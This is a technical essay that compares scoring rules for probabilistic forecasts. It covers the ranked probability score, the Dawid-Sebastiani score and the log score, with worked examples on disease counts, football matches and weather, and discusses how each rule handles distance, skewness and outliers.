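### Why distance might matter

The main argument for the RPS is that a near miss should score better than a far one. When 10 cases come in, the RPS is 1 for a forecast of exactly 9 and 890 for a forecast of exactly 900. The log score is the same for both, because each gives 10 cases zero probability.

Gneiting and Raftery think distance matters particularly when forecasts tend to have several peaks. Suppose one forecaster puts probability one half on 4 cases and one half on 6, and another submits forecast C, which has its peaks at 0 and 10. If 5 cases occur, both forecasts gave the outcome probability zero. The first has an RPS of 0.5 because its peaks were one case away from the outcome, while forecast C has an RPS of 2.5 because its peaks were five cases away.

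The score also doesn't require a density. Rainfall forecasts usually give a positive probability to no rain and spread the rest over a continuous range of amounts, so there is no ordinary density at zero. The cumulative distribution covers both parts. For example, a forecaster might give a 60% chance of a dry day and assume that the amount on a wet day follows an exponential distribution with mean 5 mm. The CRPS is then 0.40 mm if the day is dry and 6.94 mm if 10 mm falls. Forecasters also can't exploit the score by placing tall spikes of density on the permitted values, because a very narrow spike holding little probability hardly changes the cumulative distribution.

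### When the forecast gave the outcome no probability

The Brier score at any one threshold is at most 1, however small the probability the forecast gave to the outcome. If all of a forecast's probability lies within two cases of the outcome, its RPS is at most 2, even if the forecast gave the outcome zero probability.

For example, suppose we move the 17.5% that forecast A gives to 5 cases to the neighbouring counts, half to 4 and half to 6. This gapped forecast differs from A in its cumulative probabilities only at thresholds 4 and 5. If 5 cases occur, the RPS rises from 0.51 to 0.67, whereas the log score rises from 1.74 to infinity. The gapped forecast still has a better RPS than forecast B, which gave 5 cases a probability of 12.3% and scores 0.73.

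Critics of distance-sensitive scores object to this, and forecast C shows why. Its RPS is 2.5 if 5 cases occur, a count to which it gave no probability, and the same if 10 occur, to which it gave 50%. The score is 2.5 for every count from 0 to 10, because the average distance to 0 and 10 is always 5. If 15 cases occur, C has the best score of the three, although it gave that count no probability and A and B gave it some. This is because half of C's probability was at 10, while A and B had most of theirs further from 15.

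The constant score of 2.5 is less of a problem than it looks, because evaluators compare forecasts with one another. C scores 2 points worse than A when 5 cases occur and 1.3 points better when 10 occur. If A is the true distribution, C has an expected RPS of 2.52 and A has 1.25, so C does worse on average. The result for 15 cases is harder to defend to someone who thinks a forecaster should be penalized for calling an outcome impossible if it then happens.

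### Five football matches

Researchers in football forecasting have disputed whether a score should take distance into account. A match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win, and forecasters give a probability to each. Constantinou and Fenton (2012) argued in *Solving the Problem of Inadequate Scoring Rules* that these outcomes have an order. If the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal for a draw and two for a win, so a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is.

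Constantinou repeats the argument in his doctoral thesis and contrasts lottery numbers with temperatures. If the winning lottery number is 10, a guess of 9 is no closer than a guess of 49. But if tomorrow's temperature is 10 °C, a forecast of 9 °C is closer than one of 49 °C. He considers football results to be ordered, as temperatures are. None of the nine earlier football studies that he and Fenton reviewed had used a score that takes the order of the outcomes into account.

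To test the scores, Constantinou and Fenton invented five matches, each with a result and two competing forecasts, α and β. They argued that α was the better forecast every time. In the table, the probabilities are for a home win, a draw and an away win, and each pair of scores gives α first. The RPS has two thresholds, "home win" and "home win or draw". (The original paper divides the sum by 2, which does not affect any ranking.)

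| Match | Result | α | β | RPS | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home win | 100 / 0 / 0% | 90 / 10 / 0% | 0, 0.010 | 0, 0.020 | 0, 0.105 |
| 2 | Home win | 80 / 10 / 10% | 50 / 25 / 25% | 0.050, 0.313 | 0.060, 0.375 | 0.223, 0.693 |
| 3 | Draw | 35 / 30 / 35% | 60 / 30 / 10% | 0.245, 0.370 | 0.735, 0.860 | 1.204, 1.204 |
| 4 | Home win | 60 / 25 / 15% | 60 / 15 / 25% | 0.183, 0.223 | 0.245, 0.245 | 0.511, 0.511 |
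| 5 | Home win | 57 / 33 / 10% | 60 / 20 / 20% | 0.195, 0.200 | 0.304, 0.240 | 0.562, 0.511 |

In matches 1 and 2, α gave the result more probability. In match 3 both forecasts gave the draw 30%, but α split the rest evenly between the teams, while β strongly favoured the home team. Constantinou reports that all the football experts he and Fenton informally asked preferred α. In match 4 both gave the home win 60%, and α gave the draw more of the remaining 40%.

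Constantinou calls match 5 the most controversial, because α gave the result less probability than β did. He defends α by imagining a gambler who bets that the away team will not win. That bet pays out on a home win or a draw, to which α gave a combined 90% and β gave 80%.

Only the RPS favours α in all five matches. The log and Brier scores both tie in match 4 and favour β in match 5, and the log score also ties in match 3. Constantinou and Fenton concluded that the earlier studies had used inadequate scores, though they did not claim that the RPS was the only suitable one.

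### Wheatcroft's rebuttal

Wheatcroft (2019) argues in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* that nobody can tell from one result which forecast is better. If the true probabilities in match 1 had been β's 90% and 10%, the home win would have been the likely result, but α would still have been the worse forecast. Over a series of such matches, a draw would eventually have shown this. The forecasts have to be compared by their expected scores under the true probabilities, which are unknown.

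Wheatcroft therefore drew many possible true distributions at random for each match and calculated which forecast would have the better expected score under each rule. In match 5 the rules sometimes disagree. For example, if a home win is certain, the RPS gives α the better score and the other two give β the better score. He finds this counterintuitive, since α gains from probability placed on a draw that cannot happen.

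The disagreement over match 5 nearly disappears if we average each score over the possible outcomes. If the true probability of a home win is 60%, α has the better expected RPS when the true probability of an away win is below 14.6%. The limit is 14.2% for the log score and 14.0% for the Brier score. All three expected scores depend mostly on whether α's 10% or β's 20% is closer to the true probability of an away win, and the scores looked so different only because they were computed from a single home win.

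Wheatcroft also thinks the argument that α was "more indicative" of a home win is arbitrary. If α had given 30% to the draw and 13% to the away win, β would have had the better RPS. He says a gambler who wants to bet against an away win should score the forecasts for that yes-or-no event separately, because a forecaster may be good at judging away wins but poor at telling home wins from draws.

Instead of the five verdicts, he proposes testing how many matches a score needs to identify a forecaster who always states the true probabilities.

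For each of the five pairs, he simulated n matches and drew each result from α or β with equal chance. The perfect forecaster always issued the distribution that had produced the result, and the imperfect forecaster always issued the other one. A score succeeded if its mean was lower for the perfect forecaster.

The log score did at least about as well as the RPS for all five pairs, except at some very small values of n. The RPS fell furthest behind in match 4. Both forecasts gave a home win 60%, so a home win is no evidence about which is right, and the log score treats them equally. But the RPS favours α by 0.04 after every home win, because α gave more probability to "home win or draw", and this adds noise to the comparison. By a normal approximation, picking the perfect forecaster 95% of the time takes about 105 matches with the log score and about 170 with the RPS.

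In Match 1, when β is the truth, the imperfect forecaster issues α, which gives a home win probability 1 and every other outcome probability 0. A single draw then makes that forecaster's mean log score permanently infinite. Under the RPS, the draw adds 0.19 more to the imperfect forecaster's score than to the perfect one's, and 20 home wins in matches where β is the truth are enough to offset that difference.

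In a more realistic experiment, Wheatcroft converted bookmakers' odds on tens of thousands of English league matches into probabilities. He picked one set of probabilities as the truth, drew a result from it, and used another set close to it as the imperfect forecast. He limited the average difference per outcome to 1, 2.5, 5 or 10 percentage points. At the two tightest limits, the log score identified the perfect forecaster most often, followed by the Brier score and then the RPS. At the two looser limits, the Brier score and the RPS generally did not differ significantly, but the log score still tended to beat both. He strongly recommends the log score for football.

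### Whose errors grow with distance

Wheatcroft's criticism of the five matches is convincing, because a score can agree with intuition about five single results and still be a poor guide to which forecaster is better. But his experiments favour the log score almost by design. One of the two candidates is always exactly right, and the difference in total log score is the logarithm of their likelihood ratio, which statisticians have long known to be the best way to tell two fully specified candidates apart. Wheatcroft accepts that no real forecaster is perfect but leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast a score should prefer.

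The choice of score matters for imperfect forecasts because users act on them in different ways. If A is the truth, a hospital that opens extra beds when the probability of 10 or more cases is high enough gets the same 3% from the gapped forecast as from A, whereas B would give it 9%. The RPS suits this hospital because it also ranks the gapped forecast ahead of B, with divergences of 0.015 and 0.046. But a gambler who splits her money across the exact counts according to the gapped forecast loses everything the first time 5 cases occur, which takes about six weeks on average. The log score suits her better because it is infinite in that week.

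The same distinction applies in football. Someone betting on a home win loses the whole stake whether the match ends in a draw or an away win, so the order of the outcomes does not matter to that bet. The order does matter to someone forecasting the final league table, since a win earns three points, a draw one and a defeat none. Even then the RPS does not fit exactly, because it weights both thresholds equally, while the gap between a win and a draw is two points and the gap between a draw and a defeat is only one.

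## The Dawid-Sebastiani score: only the forecast mean and variance count

The ranked probability score uses a forecast's whole distribution. The Dawid-Sebastiani score (DSS) uses only two numbers from it, the mean μ and the variance v:

DSS(F, y) = ln v + (y − μ)²/v

The first term is lower for sharper forecasts. The second is the squared standardised error, the squared miss divided by the forecast variance. A miss of one standard deviation adds 1 and a miss of two adds 4. The preprint of Held and Meyer has a minus sign before the second term, but this is a misprint, since larger misses would then lower the penalty. *Predictive Inference Based on Markov Chain Monte Carlo Output* (Krüger, Lerch and colleagues, 2016) gives the formula with the correct plus sign.

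Forecasts A, B and C all have a mean of 5, and their variances are 5, 10 and 25.

| Cases next week | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.61 | 4.80 | 4.22 |
| 5 | 1.61 | 2.30 | 3.22 |
| 10 | 6.61 | 4.80 | 4.22 |
| 15 | 21.61 | 12.30 | 7.22 |

A forecast's DSS is lowest when the outcome equals its mean, even if the forecast gave that outcome zero probability. C gets its lowest score, 3.22, if 5 cases occur, although it gave that count zero probability. It scores 4.22 if 10 cases occur, a count to which it gave 50%. C also has the best DSS of the three forecasts if 9 cases occur, another count to which it gave zero probability, because its large variance reduces the penalty for an outcome 4 above its mean.

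### Why the formula has a logarithm

The squared standardised error is not a usable score by itself, because a forecaster can bring the penalty as close to zero as she likes by reporting a huge variance. Thorarinsdottir (2021) raises the question of such hedging in the lecture slides *Forecast evaluation II*. An early attempt to repair the squared error added the forecast variance, giving (y − μ)² + v. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, points out that the forecaster then does best by reporting a variance of zero, even though the formula resembles the familiar sum of squared bias and variance.

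The table shows the expected penalties if A is the true distribution and the forecaster reports the correct mean with various variances.

| Reported variance | Squared standardised error | Squared error plus variance | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 6 | 5.00 |
| 5 (the truth) | 1.00 | 10 | 2.61 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 15 | 2.80 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 55 | 4.01 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 505 | 6.22 |

Only the DSS is lowest at the true variance. To see why, let m be the expected squared miss, so that the expected DSS is ln v + m/v. Its slope in v is

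1/v − m/v² = (v − m)/v²,

which is negative when v is below m and positive when v is above it. The minimum is therefore at v = m, where the expected penalty is ln m + 1. The expected squared miss m is the true variance plus the squared error of the forecast mean, so it is smallest when the mean is right. The best report is then the true mean with the true variance.

The argument does not depend on the shape of either distribution, so the DSS is proper for all forecasts with a finite variance above zero. A point forecast, which is certain of one value, has zero variance, so the formula is undefined. Unlike the ranked probability score, the DSS cannot compare point forecasts with probabilistic ones.

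A forecaster whose mean is wrong gets her best expected score by reporting a variance larger than the true one. If A is the true distribution and she reports a mean of 7, her expected squared error is 5 + 2² = 9, so her best variance is 9.

Waghmare and Ziegel note that the mean and variance are elicitable as a pair, meaning that some score makes the true pair the unique best report, but that the variance alone is not. Forecast C shows why. Suppose a score for a reported variance alone always made the true variance the unique best report. If the count were certain to be 0, the best report would be zero, and likewise if it were certain to be 10. Under C each of these happens half the time, so the expected penalty for any report is the average of its penalties in the two certain cases. Zero would therefore still be the best report, even though C's variance is 25.

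### A normal forecast in disguise

For a normal forecast with mean μ and variance v, the log score is

LogS = ½ ln(2π) + ½ ln v + (y − μ)²/(2v).

Doubling the log score of a normal forecast and subtracting ln(2π), which is about 1.84, gives the DSS. A normal temperature forecast with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 2 °C has a log score of 2.11 and a DSS of 2.39 if the temperature turns out to be 22 °C. The two scores always rank normal forecasts the same way. Any other forecast gets the same DSS as a normal forecast with the same mean and variance.

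Krüger and colleagues give the divergence. If the forecast has mean μ and variance v, and the truth has mean μ₀ and variance v₀, it is

v₀/v − ln(v₀/v) − 1 + (μ − μ₀)²/v.

The DSS divergence is 0.193 a week for forecasting B when A is the truth, and 0.307 for forecasting A when B is the truth. Both are close to twice the log score's divergences of 0.094 and 0.146. For forecast C when A is the truth, the divergence is 0.81 under the DSS but infinite under the log score.

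The divergence is zero whenever the forecast has the right mean and variance, so the DSS is proper but not strictly proper. For example, a forecast that gives 80% probability to 5 cases, 10% to 0 and 10% to 10 has mean 5 and variance 5, the same as A, so the two forecasts always have the same DSS. If A is the truth, then in about 80% of weeks the count will be one to which the three-point forecast gave zero probability, making its log score infinite. The ranked probability score also separates the two forecasts, with a divergence of 0.26 cases a week for the three-point forecast.

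### When the mean and variance are all there is

The DSS, like Bernardo's argument for the log score, came out of work on the design of experiments. Dawid and Sebastiani (1999), in *Coherent dispersion criteria for optimal experimental design*, characterised the coherent design criteria that depend only on the dispersion (covariance) matrix of the unknown quantities, and described the corresponding decision problems. The unknowns can be model parameters or future observations. The DSS is one of the resulting class of scores.

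Held and Meyer consider the score particularly useful when the mean and variance of a forecast are available but the full distribution is not. This often happens when a model's parameters are uncertain. Suppose the weekly count is Poisson with an unknown rate, and the forecaster's beliefs about the rate have mean 5 and variance 5. The full forecast averages infinitely many Poisson distributions, and for most beliefs about the rate that average has no simple formula. But the mean of the count is 5, and its variance is the average Poisson variance plus the variance of the rate, 5 + 5 = 10. That is enough to compute the DSS. (If the beliefs about the rate follow a gamma distribution, the full forecast is B.)

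Lindgren uses a simulation to show what the DSS adds to the squared error. He generated 20 normally distributed observations whose mean fell and whose variance rose steeply as another variable increased. He then fitted three models and scored their forecasts of 2,000 new observations, some outside the range of the original data.

| Model | Mean squared error | Mean DSS |
|---|---|---|
| Constant mean, constant variance | 8.29 | 6.35 |
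| Changing mean, constant variance | 7.39 | 4.82 |
| Changing mean, changing variance | 6.99 | 1.51 |
| The truth | 6.68 | 1.08 |

The second model's squared error is only 6% higher than the third's, but their DSS values differ by 3.31. If the forecasts are treated as normal, the third model gave the observations about five times as much density as the second, on geometric average. The simulation suits the DSS because the observations were normal, and a normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and variance.

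*Coherent Disaggregation and Uncertainty Quantification for Spatially Misaligned Data* (2025) uses the mean squared error and mean DSS at 56,809 locations to compare models of an intensity that varies across Nepal.

### Several quantities at once

A health office may want a joint forecast for several districts. The score then uses the vector of means μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variances of the counts and the covariances between them:

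DSS(F, y) = ln det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ)

*Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that, as in one dimension, the score is equivalent to the log score for normal forecasts but applies to any forecast with a finite mean and covariance. The covariance matrix must be invertible, so estimating it from simulated samples requires more samples than forecast quantities, according to *Regions of Reliability in the Evaluation of Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts* (2023), and even then the estimate can be unstable.

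Suppose two forecasters both give each of two districts a mean of 5 and a variance of 5. One treats the districts as independent, and the other gives their counts a correlation of 0.8. Scoring each district separately could never tell these forecasters apart. The joint score can:

| Cases in the two districts | Independent | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 9 | 9.62 | 5.75 |
| 9 and 1 | 9.62 | 34.20 |

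The correlated forecast does much better if both districts are 4 above their means, and much worse if one is 4 above and the other 4 below.

The first term, ln det Σ, is the log determinant sharpness, which measures how concentrated a joint forecast is. For normal forecasts, the square root of the determinant is proportional to the area of the ellipse that contains a given share of the probability. The determinant is 25 for the independent forecast and 9 for the correlated one, so the correlated forecast's ellipse is 40% smaller. If a forecast has the right means and covariances, the second term averages d for d quantities, which is 2 here. A much higher average indicates overconfidence or wrong means.

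Both terms grow with the number of quantities d, so it is common to divide the score and the log determinant sharpness by 2d, as Held and Meyer do. For normal forecasts, the scaled DSS is the log score per quantity minus a constant of about 0.92.

Ziel and Berk (2019), in *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation*, object that the first two moments are not sufficient for many applications. Two forecasts can have the same covariance matrix but disagree about how often two districts will have an outbreak in the same week, which matters to a hospital that serves both. The energy score, which extends the CRPS to several dimensions, is strictly proper and can in principle detect such differences.

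### Squared distance in place of distance

The DSS is also related to the CRPS. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local Scale Invariance and Robustness of Proper Scoring Rules*, start from kernel scores, a family that replaces the distance in the CRPS by some other measure of how far apart two values are. If X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast, squared distance gives

E(X − y)² − ½ E(X − X′)² = [v + (y − μ)²] − v = (y − μ)².

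The variance cancels, leaving the squared error of the forecast mean. To bring the spread of the forecast back in, Bolin and Wallin standardise the score. They divide the average distance from the forecast to the outcome by the average distance between two draws, and add half the logarithm of the latter. (They treat scores as rewards, so the signs here are reversed.) With D for the chosen measure of distance, the penalty is

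E D(X, y) / E D(X, X′) + ½ ln E D(X, X′).

Plain distance gives the scaled CRPS. With squared distance, the two averages are v + (y − μ)² and 2v, and the penalty is half the DSS plus a constant of about 0.85. Bolin and Wallin show that both scores are locally scale invariant, so equal relative errors receive the same penalty whatever the spread of the quantity forecast. For example, the divergence of the DSS for a variance twice the true one is the same whether the district expects 5 cases or 5,000.

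The choice of distance explains C's odd scores. The average distance from C's two values is the same for outcomes of 5 and 10, so the scaled CRPS is 1.80 for both. The average squared distance is 25 for an outcome of 5 but 50 for an outcome of 10, so the DSS is better for 5, the outcome in the middle.

It also explains why only the scaled CRPS is strictly proper. The average squared distance to every possible outcome depends only on the mean and variance, whereas the average absolute distance determines the whole distribution, because its slope at any value determines the probability below that value.

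### Skewed counts

Case counts cannot fall below zero and can rise very high, so their distributions often have a long upper tail. But the DSS gives the same score to outcomes equally far above and below the mean. Forecast A scores 6.61 for both 0 and 10 cases, although it gave 10 cases almost three times as much probability as 0.

When counts are more strongly skewed, a poor forecast can get a better DSS than a good one. Suppose weekly counts follow a geometric distribution with mean 5 and variance 30, where 0 is the most likely count and the probability falls by a constant factor with each additional case. One forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 30, which gives 18% probability to values below zero. Another issues a geometric distribution with mean 6 and variance 42, which has the right shape but a slightly high mean.

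| Forecast | DSS divergence | Log score divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 5, variance 30 | 0 | 0.42 |
| Geometric, mean 6, variance 42 | 0.075 | 0.013 |

The DSS gives the normal forecast the same score as the truth, and ranks it ahead of the geometric forecast. The log score, taking the normal density at each count as its probability, puts the normal forecast about thirty times further from the truth than the geometric forecast.

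Skewness may also explain why the log score and the DSS disagree in Held and Meyer's study of influenza in Switzerland, which made forecasts up to 30 weeks ahead for four seasons. The count model that had done well one week ahead had a better mean log score than another negative binomial model (9.12 against 9.25) but a worse mean DSS (19.61 against 16.13). Held and Meyer attribute its high DSS to the excessive uncertainty of its forecasts. If the whole gap in DSS came from the logarithm of the variance, the model's variance would be about 32 times as large as the other's. A long upper tail can inflate the variance this much while hardly changing the probability of the counts that occur.

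The problem can remain at larger counts. A Poisson distribution becomes nearly symmetric as its mean grows, but a negative binomial distribution can stay skewed. If the mean of forecast B rose from 5 to 500 while the relative uncertainty about the underlying rate stayed the same, the forecast's skewness would fall only from 0.95 to 0.89.

One remedy is to score the skewness as well. The error-spread score, which *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation* (2024) covers alongside the DSS, is

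[(y − μ)² − v − s(y − μ)]²,

where s is the forecast's skewness times its standard deviation. For forecast A, s is 1, and the penalty is 625 if no cases occur and 225 if 10 occur, so the less likely count now costs more. The forecaster has to know a third moment, however, and forecasts that share all three moments still tie.

The DSS is proper for skewed distributions as well as normal ones, so no forecast has a better expected score than one with the true mean and variance. Lindgren describes such a score as targeting particular properties of the forecast, here the mean and standard deviation. Using the DSS is reasonable if the office's decisions depend only on those two numbers, or if forecasters can supply nothing more. It is less suitable for an office deciding whether to hold beds free, which needs the probability of 10 or more cases. A and the three-point forecast have the same mean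 and variance, but that probability is 3% under A and 10% under the three-point forecast.

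## How each score treats an outcome the forecast thought very unlikely

Five cases is an ordinary weekly count under both forecast A and forecast B, but the two give different probabilities to high counts. A week with 15 cases should occur about once in 6,400 weeks under A and about once in 270 under B. The table shows each forecast's penalty in an ordinary week and in a week with 15 cases.

| Score | A, 5 cases | B, 5 cases | A, 15 cases | B, 15 cases |
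|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 1.74 | 2.10 | 8.76 | 5.60 |
| RPS | 0.51 | 0.73 | 8.75 | 8.30 |
| DSS | 1.61 | 2.30 | 21.61 | 12.30 |

All three scores rank A ahead of B in an ordinary week with 5 cases and behind B in a rare week with 15, but by different margins. Under the log score, A gains 0.355 on B in the ordinary week and loses 3.157 in the rare one, so A needs about nine ordinary weeks to make up for one rare week. Under the RPS, A gains 0.224 and loses 0.453, so it needs about two. Under the DSS, it needs about 13.

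Suppose that five weeks have 5 cases each and a sixth has 15. The RPS ranks A first, with a mean of 1.88 against 1.99. The log score ranks B first, with 2.68 against 2.91, and so does the DSS, with 3.97 against 4.94. B gave this sequence of counts about four times the probability that A gave it, so the six weeks are evidence for B over A. The RPS still ranks A first because A's probability lay closer to the count in five weeks and only slightly further away in the sixth.

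### How fast the penalties grow

When the outcome y lies above nearly all of a forecast's probability, the average distance from the forecast to y is y minus the forecast mean. The RPS is then y − 5 − 1.25 for A and y − 5 − 1.73 for B, where 1.25 and 1.73 are half the average distance between two draws from each forecast. Each further case adds 1 to both penalties, so A's penalty stays 0.48 above B's. No single count, however large, can therefore outweigh A's advantage over more than about 2.2 weeks with 5 cases.

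The DSS adds (y − 5)²/5 for A and (y − 5)²/10 for B, so both penalties and the gap between them grow with the square of the distance between y and 5.

Under A, moving from y to y + 1 cases multiplies the probability by 5/(y + 1), so the log score's penalty rises by ln[(y + 1)/5]. It rises by 1.16 from 15 to 16 cases and by 2.48 from 59 to 60. These increases keep getting larger, so the total penalty grows like y · ln y. Under B, the same move multiplies the probability by (y + 5)/(2y + 2), which approaches one half as y grows. Each further case then adds a little under ln 2, or 0.69, so the penalty grows almost linearly.

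The next table gives the number of weeks with 5 cases that A needs to make up for a single week with a high count.

| Cases in the rare week | Log score | RPS | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| 30 | 50 | 2 | 89 |
| 60 | 184 | 2 | 435 |

For a continuous quantity, the log score likewise depends on how fast the forecast density falls in the tails. A normal density falls like e^(−z²/2), where z is the distance from the mean in standard deviations, so the log score grows with the square of the distance. A Laplace density has exponential tails, so the log score grows linearly with the distance. If the tails follow a power law, falling like 1/x⁴ for example, doubling the distance adds only 4 · ln 2, or about 2.77, to the score, however far out the outcome is.

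| Forecast | Log score | RPS or CRPS | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | quadratic | linear | quadratic |
| Poisson | y · ln y | linear | quadratic |
| Negative binomial, Laplace | linear | linear | quadratic |
| Power law with finite variance | logarithmic | linear | quadratic |

For a forecast with power-law tails, the log score is the least sensitive of the three to a distant outcome. Take a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tails fall like 1/x⁴. If the outcome moves from 10 to 100, the log score rises from 8.1 to 17.2, the CRPS from 9.2 to 99.2 and the DSS from 34 to 3,334. The log score depends on how improbable the forecast made the outcome, so distance matters only to the extent that the forecast's tail makes distant outcomes less likely. For thin-tailed forecasts, the log score is more sensitive to outliers than the CRPS, but the DSS can be more sensitive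 still. The common claim that the log score is the most sensitive to outliers is therefore not true in general.

### Sea-level pressure and the low-spread cases

Gneiting and Raftery describe the log score as "highly sensitive to extreme cases" after an experiment with 48-hour forecasts of sea-level pressure over the Pacific Northwest. Each forecast was a normal distribution centred on the average of five runs of a weather model. Its standard deviation was that of the five runs multiplied by a fixed factor, because such runs usually agree too closely. Over 16,015 records, the log score was best with a factor of 2.41 and the CRPS with a factor of 1.62.

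Gneiting and Raftery trace the high factor, 2.41, to records in which the five runs almost coincided. If the runs have a standard deviation of 0.2 millibars and the pressure turns out 3 millibars from their average, the log score is 23.1 worse with the factor 1.62 than with 2.41, while the CRPS is only 0.09 millibars worse. The larger factor can worsen the log score by at most ln(2.41/1.62), or 0.40, on any one record, so this record outweighs at least 58 records on which the smaller factor scores better.

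The 50% intervals contained the outcome half the time at a factor of 1.78, and the 90% intervals contained it nine times out of ten at 2.11. The log score's factor made both intervals too wide and the CRPS's factor made both too narrow, so we can't conclude from this that the CRPS found the better factor.

Gneiting and Raftery mention that Weigend and Shi had similar concerns in 2000 and considered trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme scores. Trimming removes the problem, but the comparison is no longer proper, because if the worst 1% of penalties never count, a forecaster can give zero probability to anything she expects less than 1% of the time.

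### A definition of robustness

Bolin and Wallin call a scoring rule robust if, for every forecast, the penalty stays below some limit however far away the outcome is. If the penalty grows like a power of the outcome's size, they call the exponent the model-sensitivity for that forecast. The score's sensitivity index is its largest model-sensitivity across the forecasts considered.

The sensitivity index is 1 for the CRPS and 2 for the DSS. For the log score, Bolin and Wallin find a model-sensitivity of 2 under a normal forecast and 1 under a Laplace forecast. Forecast densities with lighter tails give higher values, such as 4 for a density that falls like e^(−x⁴), so the log score has no finite index unless the evaluator restricts the forecasts.

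None of the three scores is robust by this definition, which concerns the penalty of a single forecast. Evaluators, however, compare two forecasts. The RPS of A and the RPS of B both grow without limit, but the difference between them never exceeds 0.48. Under the RPS or CRPS, one outcome can shift the comparison between any two forecasts with finite means by only a limited amount. Under the DSS, the shift has no limit whenever the variances differ.

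Bolin and Wallin show how an outlier can affect a ranking by comparing two models that each forecast two quantities with normal distributions. For the first quantity, both models have mean 0, but the standard deviation is 0.01 in model 1 and 0.1 in model 2. The outcome is 0. For the second quantity, model 1 has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.8, and model 2 has mean 4.9 and standard deviation 0.85. The outcome is 0.5, more than five standard deviations from the mean under both models.

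| Penalty | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log score, first quantity | −3.69 | −1.38 |
| Log score, second quantity | 16.52 | 14.15 |
| Log score, mean | 6.42 | 6.38 |
| CRPS, first quantity | 0.002 | 0.023 |
| CRPS, second quantity | 4.049 | 3.920 |
| CRPS, mean | 2.025 | 1.972 |
| Scaled CRPS, mean | 1.70 | 2.09 |

The log score and the CRPS both rank model 2 first. Bolin and Wallin find this unintuitive, since model 1 is clearly better for the first quantity and both models are about equally wrong for the second. Only the scaled CRPS ranks model 1 first.

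The example is a weaker argument against the log score than it looks. Model 1 gave the first outcome exactly ten times as much density as model 2 did, and model 2 gave the second outcome 10.6 times as much as model 1 did, so the log score nearly ties them. This is hard to fault, because one model gave ten times as much density as the other to an outcome that both considered almost impossible. The CRPS ranks model 2 first mostly because the score depends on the scale of each quantity, which the next section discusses.

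Bolin and Wallin also construct a robust CRPS. It replaces the distance between two values by the same distance capped at a chosen limit c, and the penalty becomes

E min(|X − y|, c) − ½ E min(|X − X′|, c),

which is still proper and can never exceed c. With a cap of 5 cases, A scores 0.56 after 5 cases and 3.81 after 15, and B scores 0.87 and 3.44. One week with 15 cases now outweighs 1.2 weeks with 5, compared with 2.0 under the ordinary RPS.

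A simulation tested the cap on 100 or 200 observations of a random surface with variance 1. Each score was used to choose between the correct model of the surface and a slightly wrong one. When a random error with standard deviation 5 was added to a single observation, the wrong model was chosen more often under every score, but the capped versions were less affected. Without the error, capping at 2 made little difference.

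The cap has to be a fixed number of units, which limits its use. A cap of 5 cases has little effect in a village where 3 cases would be extraordinary, and it hides real differences in a city that reports hundreds. Bolin and Wallin say they know of no proper score that protects against outliers relative to the true spread of each quantity.

### An overconfident forecast or a typing error

Sensitivity to unlikely outcomes is a merit when the forecaster was overconfident, because she deserves a heavy penalty if an outcome she had all but ruled out happens. But if the outcome is a mistake in the data, a sensitive score lets one bad record decide the comparison. A and B allow a test of both cases.

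Suppose first that B is correct and A is overconfident. Weeks with 15 or more cases make up about 1% of all weeks, but they account for 29% of A's expected disadvantage under the log score, 41% under the DSS and 10% under the RPS. A good part of the evidence against A under the log score and the DSS therefore comes from the weeks in which its overconfidence shows, although a short record may contain no such week.

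Suppose that A is the truth, but that a clerk occasionally types 50 instead of 5. Under the log score, A is ahead by 0.094 on average in a correctly recorded week and falls behind by 47.5 in a week with the typing error. B therefore overtakes A in the long run if the clerk makes the mistake more often than about once in 500 weeks, or once in ten years. The threshold is about once in 1,050 weeks under the DSS and about once in 12 weeks under the RPS.

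Either reading can be right, depending on the data. If a laboratory confirms every case, a count of 50 is information about the disease, and the log score weights it appropriately. If many offices report counts by hand, an evaluator who uses the log score or the DSS should find the few weeks that affect the result most and check those counts with the offices. Simply deleting those weeks would bring back the problem with trimmed means.

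### Which forecasts gain from the difference

The reaction to unlikely outcomes also gives each score a lean towards wide or narrow forecasts. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, compare a forecast that has the right shape and too much spread with one that has too little by the same factor. For the normal distribution with the right mean, the divergences are:

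| Forecast standard deviation | Log score | CRPS | DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true one | 0.807 | 0.046 | 1.614 |
| Twice the true one | 0.318 | 0.092 | 0.636 |

The CRPS figures are for a true standard deviation of 1. The log score and the DSS rank the wide forecast first, but the CRPS ranks the narrow one first.

Buchweitz and colleagues prove that the CRPS penalizes overstating the spread by a given factor more than understating it by the same factor, for every distribution shape with a finite mean. The CRPS divergence is symmetric, so forecasting a standard deviation of 2 when the truth is 1 gives the same divergence as forecasting 1 when the truth is 2. In units twice as large, the second case becomes a forecast of 0.5 when the truth is 1, and its divergence halves because the CRPS is in the units of the data. Doubling the spread therefore gives exactly twice the divergence of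 halving it.

They also prove that the DSS always favours the wide forecast. The log score does so for normal, Laplace, exponential and several other shapes. But it scores the two forecasts equally for the Cauchy distribution, whose tails follow a power law, and favours the narrow one for the inverse gamma distribution. This fits the growth rates above, since a narrow forecast with heavy tails still leaves some probability for distant outcomes.

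Buchweitz and colleagues found that the log score favored wide forecasts more than the CRPS did when ranking ten leading forecasters of weekly Covid-19 deaths in the US states. The log score ranked each of the four forecasters with the widest forecasts at least as high as the CRPS did, and two places higher on average. It ranked each of the four with the narrowest forecasts no higher than the CRPS did, and 1.75 places lower on average. The researchers found the same pattern among the best teams in a competition to forecast retail sales.

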